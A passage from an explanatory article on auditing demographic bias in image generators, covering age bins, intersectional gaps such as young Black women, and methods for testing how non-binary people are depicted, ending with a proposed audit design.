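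The result for SANA depends heavily on the boundary at 20, because teenagers and young adults often look alike in generated pictures. If FairFace underestimated ages by only a few years, many of the people it labelled as under 20 would belong in the next bin. But it labelled all of SANA's people as under 40, so the general bias towards youth does not depend on that boundary.

Merging everyone under 40 into one bin makes the bias look smaller. Of the people Qwen generated, 82.1% were under 40, compared with 62.7% in the world target, an excess of about 19 points. But more than 80% of Qwen's people were aged 20 to 39, an excess of at least 50 points over the world's 30%. That leaves at most about 2% for children and teenagers, who make up roughly a third of the world's population. In the merged bin, this shortage cancels more than half of the excess of young adults.

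Wide bins can also hide the effect of a prompt. When Wei and colleagues added "angry" to prompts, the average share of people aged 20 to 39 fell from 80.3% to 40.4%, while the share aged 40 to 59 rose from 7.5% to 53.8%. If most of this change came from drawing people aged 45 instead of 35, an audit using *HoloFair*'s bins would have found little difference, because both ages fall in its middle bin.

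### Age combined with gender and race

A generator can have balanced totals for every attribute and still leave out whole groups of people. If it draws 50 young women and 50 old men, it has equal numbers of men and women and of young and old people, but no old women. The score in *HoloFair* would not reveal this, because it treats each attribute separately. *HoloFair* leaves combinations to future work.

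To find such gaps, an auditor has to count each combination of attributes, or cell. The number of cells is the product of the numbers of categories, so it grows quickly:

| Categories | Cells | Average images per cell in a sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 genders × 4 races × 3 ages | 24 | 42 |
| 2 genders × 5 races × 3 ages | 30 | 33 |
| 2 genders × 4 races × 5 ages | 40 | 25 |
| 2 genders × 7 races × 9 ages | 126 | 8 |
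| 3 gender labels × 7 races × 9 ages | 189 | 5 |

The fourth row uses all of FairFace's categories, and the fifth adds a label for androgynous figures. If the target for a cell is 42 images, chance alone can easily produce 30 to 54. If the target is eight, the range is about 2 to 13, so the auditor could miss a group that appears at half the target rate.

Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, faced the same problem when they tested gender classifiers on combinations of race, age, lighting, image quality and accessories such as glasses. In the worst combination, a classifier was 26 percentage points less accurate than it was overall. They report the worst results only for groups above a minimum size, because accuracy measured on a handful of pictures is unreliable.

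An auditor of an image generator should not drop small groups in this way, because a small or empty cell may be the most important finding. If none of 1,000 images shows an old Black woman, for example, the generator's true rate is probably below 0.3%. The auditor should apply the minimum to the number of images expected in a cell under the target, not to the number generated.

#### Young Black women

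Wei and colleagues sorted 1,000 images from each generator into the 24 cells in the first row of the table. On average, 16.5 cells contained fewer than ten images, with a range from 11 for FLUX to 20 for Proteus and SANA. Old people were the most likely to be missing. Seven of the eight rarest groups were aged 60 or over, and five of the eight were female.

The researchers drew particular attention to young Black women, who averaged only 1.3% of the images. "Young" here means under 40, so the group also includes girls. They calculated an expected share by multiplying the three shares in the world target:

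0.627 (under 40) × 0.497 (female) × 0.169 (Black) = 5.27%

They also calculated what each generator would produce if its own shares of young, female and Black people combined at random:

| Generator | Share if the attributes combined at random | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | 9.3% | 6.4% |
| FLUX | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Kolors | 0.1% | 0% |
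| Hunyuan | 0.1% | 0% |
| Proteus | Under 0.1% | 0% |
| SANA | 0% | 0% |

The last four models drew almost no Black people of any gender or age, so a count by race alone would have revealed the problem. Wei and colleagues argue that FLUX, Stable Diffusion and Qwen have a further bias, because they drew fewer young Black women than their separate totals for age, race and gender would suggest.

The evidence that models produce fewer young Black women than their separate totals would suggest is strong only for Stable Diffusion, which produced six instead of the expected 23. FLUX fell short by six images out of 1,000 and Qwen by four, and chance could easily explain both. Wan2.1 has a clearer shortfall, with 64 images instead of 93, although Wei and colleagues treat it as the exception because it exceeded the 5.27% world figure.

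The world figure is probably too low. Multiplying the shares assumes that race and age are unrelated, but sub-Saharan Africa's population is much younger than the world average. If 80% of Black people are under 40, the expected share rises to 6.7%, slightly more than even Wan2.1 generated. The average of 1.3% is far below both estimates.

### Choosing and checking the bins

Auditors should choose age bins that fit their question. To study age discrimination under American law, they need a boundary at 40, where the law's protection starts. A bin for ages 30 to 59 mixes people on both sides of that boundary, however accurate the labels are. To measure how often a generator draws old people, they need a boundary at 60 or 70, and may not need to separate people in their twenties from people in their thirties. They should choose the boundaries before looking at the results, because afterwards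 they could often find a set that makes the generator look balanced.

Whatever age bins an auditor reports, it helps to keep the most detailed labels available, such as BiasPainter's ages in years, because the bins can't be split later without them.

With detailed age labels, the auditor can test whether a finding holds with other boundaries, for example by moving each boundary by about the classifier's average error. If a generator draws too few people over 40, the auditor can repeat the count with boundaries at 37 and 43 and adjust the target to match. A classifier such as FairFace returns only age ranges, so the auditor has to move the boundary by a whole bin or use software that estimates age in years.

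Another check needs no bins beyond the original labels. For each age, the auditor compares the share of generated people below that age with the share in the target. For the earlier example of people aged 20 to 29, 30 to 39 and 60 to 69, the comparison looks like this:

| | Generated | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0% | 17% |
| Under 20 | 0% | 25% |
| Under 30 | 33% | 33% |
| Under 40 | 67% | 44% |
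| Under 50 | 67% | 56% |
| Under 60 | 67% | 67% |
| Under 70 | 100% | 83% |

The generated and target shares match at only two ages, 30 and 60, which are exactly where the three-bin audit placed its boundaries.

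## How can bias against non-binary people be tested without guessing identity?

An auditor can put the identity in the prompt. If the prompt is "a non-binary surgeon", nobody has to guess from hair or clothes whether the surgeon is non-binary. The auditor also generates matching pictures of "a male surgeon" and "a female surgeon", then checks whether the generator more often shows non-binary people undressed, draws them as cartoons, distorts their faces or refuses the prompt.

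This is a test for gender-to-context bias with a third gender added. It can't show how often non-binary people appear when the prompt is just "a surgeon". With neutral prompts, an auditor can count only androgynous figures, which generators rarely seem to draw.

### An early test with identity words

Eddie Ungless, Björn Ross and Anne Lauscher ran a test of this kind for *Stereotypes and Smut*. They used ten identity words, including "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "transgender" and "cisgender", which describes people who identify with the gender assigned to them at birth. They combined these with words such as "man", "woman" and "person" and put the phrases into ten templates. Five templates were plain, and five resembled commercial uses, such as a picture of someone at a corporate event. For comparison, they included phrases with no identity word, such as "a woman". They gave the 231 prompts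 to DALL-E mini, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and each model made four images per prompt.

Six annotators labelled 984 of the images without judging anyone's gender. They recorded whether each image showed a person, how photorealistic it was on a four-point scale, and whether it contained a visible face, implied nudity, text or symbols, or a flag. Two of them also labelled a further batch, and their agreement averaged 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. They agreed perfectly on whether an image showed a person and least on whether it contained a flag, at 0.56.

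The problems differed between identities. For non-binary terms, 28% of the pictures contained text or symbols, significantly more than for phrases such as "a woman". Nudity appeared in 12% of the pictures for trans terms and 14% of those for "two-spirit", a term that some Indigenous people in North America use, but the researchers report no significant excess for non-binary terms. The evidence about symbols is modest, because the p-value was 0.038 and the researchers compared several identities on several features, so one such result could easily be chance.

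Prompts with the word "cisgender" also produced nudity, in 8% of pictures. The researchers suspect that the generators reacted to the "gender" in the word. An auditor therefore needs to compare results with both "a woman" and "a cisgender woman", to separate the effect of an identity from the effect of an unusual word.

The researchers also noticed that the generators often drew two-spirit people in pairs and in supposedly traditional dress, and gave trans women masculine features. Some trans women do have such features, so no single picture is wrong, and the stereotype appears only if a generator draws every trans woman that way.

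Stable Diffusion's safety filter replaced some pictures with black squares, most often when the prompt included "transgender", yet the model still produced pornographic images. DALL-E 2 refused several prompts for a smiling trans or cisgender person stroking a dog, but accepted the same prompt for "a man" or "a woman". The researchers think that "stroking" next to a gender term triggered its filter.

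An auditor who examines only the finished pictures will miss bias in which prompts are blocked. Suppose a generator blocks 20 of 100 prompts for non-binary people and two of 100 for women, and 5% of the remaining pictures in each group are sexualised. The rate of sexualised pictures is the same for both groups, but prompts for non-binary people are blocked ten times as often.

### What non-cisgender people want

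The researchers also surveyed 35 people who are not cisgender, 71% of whom identified as non-binary. All but two could think of ways in which image generators might harm non-cisgender people. They worried most about marketing, education and art. In their written answers, they mentioned generators reinforcing prejudice and people deliberately making transphobic pictures.

The respondents then rated seven ways in which a generator could handle words such as "non-binary", from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 7 (extremely satisfied):

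| Proposed behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Train on more pictures of non-cisgender people | 5.3 |
| Change nothing | 3.5 |
| Add a warning that the picture might be offensive | 3.0 |
| Ignore the identity word, but add a flag, pin or symbol | 2.8 |
| Ignore the identity word and explain why | 2.7 |
| Ignore all gender words | 2.5 |
| Ignore only non-cisgender identity words | 2.0 |

Any audit that measures only differences would miss the behaviour that respondents rated lowest. A generator that ignored the word "non-binary" would draw the same kinds of pictures for "a non-binary person" as for "a person", so the audit would find no difference and give it a perfect score. Many respondents described this behaviour as erasure.

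Some respondents thought a warning was an acceptable stopgap, while others felt it made being trans seem offensive in itself. A few thought a flag or pin could help, because it would indicate identity without relying on the person's appearance. Even the favourite option raised fears about who might misuse a labelled collection of pictures of marginalised people.

The sample was narrow. All 35 respondents knew something about AI, 30 were white, and 34 lived in North America, Europe or Australia. The researchers also interviewed four of them, none of whom was a trans woman.

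### Later tests of non-binary prompts

Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024), in *eXtended Multimodal Composite Association Score (xMCAS)*, extended their earlier comparison of men and women to include non-binary people. They generated 1,504 images with DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. Of these, 384 came from prompts for men, women and non-binary people, and 1,120 showed jobs, sports, objects and scenes. They took each person's gender from the prompt rather than having a classifier or human judge assign it.

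As before, they used CLIP to measure whether a generator's engineers, say, were closer to its men or its women, and by how much. They add up four versions of this male–female score, which use pictures, words or a mixture of the two. They then calculate an angle, θ, for the association with non-binary people:

tan θ = similarity to non-binary people / (1 − |male–female score|)

The researchers found that the non-binary pictures scored closer to the pictures of women than to those of men, so they added a small correction to θ. This closeness to the pictures of women is their clearest result, and it suggests that the generators drew a narrow range of non-binary people. But CLIP also processes the prompts in both generators, so part of the effect may come from CLIP's own associations.

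The angles for jobs are less informative. DALL-E 2's CEOs and beauticians have the same angle, 0.46 radians, although one job leans male and the other female. All 22 published concepts fall between 0.36 and 0.47 for both generators, above the published value for an unbiased generator, 0.32 (18.43 degrees). That neutral value is probably wrong. If it were right, the generators would associate everything from CEOs to snowboards too strongly with non-binary people. It comes from the centre of a triangle drawn on the score's two axes, not from measuring what CLIP gives unrelated pictures.

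#### Pictures rated by people

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, used human raters and closely matched prompts. They wrote 1,496 prompts that paired "a man", "a woman" or "a non-binary person" with a positive, negative or neutral description, such as "luminous" or "bloodshot" eyes. They gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and to F-Lite, a generator trained on pictures marked safe for work. Each generator received every prompt once in its short form and once after a language model had expanded it, which produced 5,984 images in total.

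Sixty people rated 1,200 of the images, three people per image. They scored how sexualised each image was from 1 to 6, and also rated its realism and the person's skin tone and apparent age. They placed the person in one of the three lightest skin types in 86.5% of ratings, judged the person to be between 18 and 34 in 74%, and scored the image in the upper half of the sexualisation scale in 22%.

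Dinkar and colleagues conclude that non-binary people came out both younger and more sexualised. The detailed results are less clear:

- With negative descriptions, the average sexualisation scores for men, women and non-binary people were within 0.07 points of one another.
- With neutral descriptions, non-binary people differed from both men and women by about 0.4 points, which was statistically significant.
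- Non-binary people's apparent age differed significantly from that of both men and women only with negative descriptions.

If non-binary people had the higher sexualisation scores, the bias would be striking, because a plain description of them produced pictures about as sexualised as an unflattering description of a man or a woman. But the tables don't state which group's scores the researchers subtracted from the other's. The researchers' reading also implies that women described in flattering terms looked more "exaggeratedly ugly" than women described neutrally. That is odd enough that someone should check the direction against the original ratings.

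The significance tests also appear to treat all 3,600 ratings as independent. Three people rated each image and four images came from each prompt, so the true uncertainty is larger. The researchers invited both women and non-binary people to take part, but their demographic table lists all 60 raters as women.

### Comparing pictures without gender labels

Some methods compare pictures without labelling anyone's gender. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni and colleagues, 2023) groups them by visual similarity. The auditor generates pictures of people from prompts that name identities, and software sorts these pictures into clusters. The auditor then generates pictures of engineers, for example, finds the cluster that each one most resembles, and checks which identity words were common in that cluster's prompts. If most of the engineers match a cluster that came mainly from prompts for men, the generator's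 engineers tend to look like the people it produces when asked for men. Mandal and colleagues consider the tool useful for exploring bias but not for measuring how much there is.

The clusters don't reliably show whether non-binary people appear among the engineers. If a generator gives nearly every "non-binary person" short dyed hair and glasses, an engineer with those features will be assigned to the same cluster. A generator that drew more such engineers would seem more inclusive, even though it was only repeating its own stereotype.

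Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, compare clothes and accessories. They put "a woman" and "a man" into 16 situations, such as riding a bike or sitting at a table, and made five pictures of each. For 15 items, including dresses, ties and boots, they asked three people questions such as "Do you see a person in a dress?" and took the majority answer. The GEP score, short for gender presentation differences, is the average gap in how often the items appear:

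GEP = (1/15) × sum of |frequency for women − frequency for men|

In a second experiment, the prompt also named the item, as in "a man in boots standing on a skateboard". The scores were:

| Generator | Item not in the prompt | Item in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All three generators had trouble drawing men in dresses even when the prompt specified a dress. Zhang and colleagues point out that CogView2 drew fewer of the items for anyone, so its low score in the first experiment doesn't mean it treats men and women equally. With 80 pictures per gender and items that appear in 6% of them, chance alone would also produce an average score of up to about 0.03, because random gaps in either direction add to the score.

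Zhang and colleagues call their results differences rather than biases because they don't assume that men and women should wear the same things. They use only "man" and "woman" because these are the most common genders in the training data, but they say that other researchers could add non-binary terms. An auditor who added "a non-binary person" as a third group would compare it separately with men and with women.

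#### Do these methods still judge gender?

Dong and Wang consider all gender prediction illegitimate to some degree, and they argue that clusters and proxies can themselves be gender predictions. For example, a researcher who uses hair length as a proxy for gender assumes that long hair means femininity.

The objection is strong against inferring gender from clusters. If an auditor reports that 10% of the engineers fell in the "non-binary" cluster, readers will take this as a count of non-binary engineers. The objection is weaker against the GEP score, because the prompt states the gender and the auditor measures the clothes. But the choice to measure dresses and ties reflects expectations about men and women, and an auditor who concludes that the non-binary people "look feminine" is still judging gender by appearance. The objection applies less to measuring nudity, distorted faces and refusals,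 because these aren't used as signs of gender.

### Models that judge androgynous faces

Chen and colleagues ran a small pilot with androgynous faces. It tested vision-language models that judge pictures, not image generators. The researchers took two real photographs for each of six occupations and edited the faces to make male, female and androgynous versions in three racial groups, giving 36 images per gender presentation. They changed only the face and prohibited edits to hairstyle, makeup, facial hair and accessories.

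They then asked for each person's likely salary bracket and education level. They received usable salary answers for 33 of the male images, 34 of the female and 32 of the androgynous. The salary gap between men and androgynous people was 0.249 (95% confidence interval 0.055 to 0.472), apparently in men's favour. The gap between men and women was smaller and could have been due to chance. The education answers for androgynous people were almost identical to those for women.

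The researchers don't state the unit of the salary gap, so it might mean 25% or a quarter of a salary bracket. They also don't name the model that gave the answers. They present the pilot as a check that their method can include a third presentation. The pilot concerns how people look, so it is not evidence about how models treat non-binary people as such.

The pilot does give auditors of image generators a reason not to leave every judgement to a model. Suppose an auditor asks a vision-language model which generated doctors look professional. If the model rates androgynous faces as less professional, the auditor may mistake the model's bias for the generator's.

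### Non-binary people have no single look

Non-binary people have no particular look, so a test can't score a generator by how recognisable its non-binary people are. If an auditor asked viewers whether each figure "looks non-binary", the generator that used the most familiar stereotype would score highest, and adding a pride flag would raise its score. A program that scores how well an image matches its prompt could reward the same stereotypes.

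One alternative is to measure variety within the group. The auditor records a few visible features and calculates the chance that two randomly chosen pictures show different combinations. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each combination, then:

variety = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Here is how the measure works for four imaginary generators and two features:

| Generator | Beard and trousers | No beard and dress | Beard and dress | No beard and trousers | Variety |
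|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| B | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| C | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.75 |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Generators A, B and C all draw beards on half of the people and dresses on half. A test such as GEP, which counts each item separately, would give them identical results. The variety score correctly puts C first, but it can't distinguish A from B, even though everyone in A follows the usual conventions for men or women and B never draws a bearded person in trousers. The score also can't show whether the pictures are insulting.

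An auditor could instead use the average distance between embeddings, which requires no list of features. But backgrounds and drawing styles also affect embeddings, so a generator that drew non-binary people as a mixture of cartoons and distorted faces might score as diverse. The auditor should therefore crop the pictures to the person, count and then exclude failed images, and compare the average distance with the averages for men and for women.

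Variety should also include race, age and body type. The annotators for *Stereotypes and Smut* saw no clearly non-white person in most of the images. One interviewee worried that generators would miss how people in the global south express gender.

#### Non-binary evaluators

Non-binary people are better placed than other viewers to recognise a tired stereotype of themselves or notice who is missing from a set of pictures. Interviewees for *Stereotypes and Smut* wanted their community involved at every stage, and one suggested collecting feedback on what "feels right" to its members. One or two advisers aren't enough, because people with similar identities disagreed sharply about the same proposal in their survey answers. An auditor should report the spread of opinions as well as the average.

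The evaluators should mainly judge sets of pictures, because a stereotype may not be visible in any single one. They should answer "Would you be comfortable with these pictures in a schoolbook?" and "Do they repeat one idea of what non-binary people look like?" rather than "Does this person look non-binary?"

Non-binary evaluators can't replace other viewers, because many of the harms that survey respondents feared depend on what everyone else learns from the pictures. A general audience should therefore judge whether the pictures seem sexualised or ridiculous. An auditor also has to recruit non-binary people deliberately. Dinkar and colleagues opened their study to non-binary people but reserved no places for them, and ended up with none on record.

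### A test an auditor could run

A practical test could use 40 scenes, half of them jobs and half everyday activities, with seven descriptions of the person: "a man", "a woman", "a person", "a cisgender person", "a left-handed person", "a non-binary person" and "a genderqueer person". Ten attempts at each combination would give 400 per description, or 2,800 in all. "Left-handed" is a control because it is an uncommon description that should have little effect on someone's clothes or on the quality of the picture.

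That is enough to find fairly large differences. If 2% of the women and 8% of the non-binary people are sexualised, the margin of error on the six-point gap is about three points. The true margin is somewhat wider because pictures of the same scene resemble one another. The auditor should estimate it by resampling whole scenes instead of single pictures.

The auditor should fix the measures and thresholds before generating anything. These are one reasonable choice:

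| Measure | Who or what supplies it | What would count as bias |
|---|---|---|
| Refused prompts and blocked pictures | A count of all attempts | A rate at least five points higher than for both men and women |
| Sexualised clothing or poses | General viewers who don't see the prompts | The same five-point gap |
| Distorted faces, cartoons or no person at all | The same viewers | The same five-point gap |
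| Flags, text and symbols | The same viewers | The same five-point gap, and clearly more than for left-handed people |
| Variety of hair, clothing, apparent race and apparent age | Annotators who record visible features | Clearly less variety than among both men and women |
| Stereotyped or demeaning portrayal | At least 30 paid non-binary evaluators, who see whole sets with their prompts | Clearly worse ratings than the same evaluators give the sets for men and women |

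The five-point threshold is a judgement about which gaps matter. The auditor should also require a gap too large to be explained by chance, and should set a stricter standard for this because the test makes several comparisons at once.

A generator that ignores the word "non-binary" could pass the first four measures but is more likely to fail the last two. If it draws "a person" as a man almost every time, it will do the same for "a non-binary person", and the evaluators can object that the set of images leaves most of them out.

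The control helps explain a failure. Suppose text or symbols appear in 28% of pictures of non-binary people, 25% of pictures of left-handed people and 5% of pictures of women. Most of the excess over women would then come from how the generator handles unusual descriptions. Non-binary people would still get worse pictures than women, but the developer would need to fix a general weakness as well as any association specific to non-binary people.
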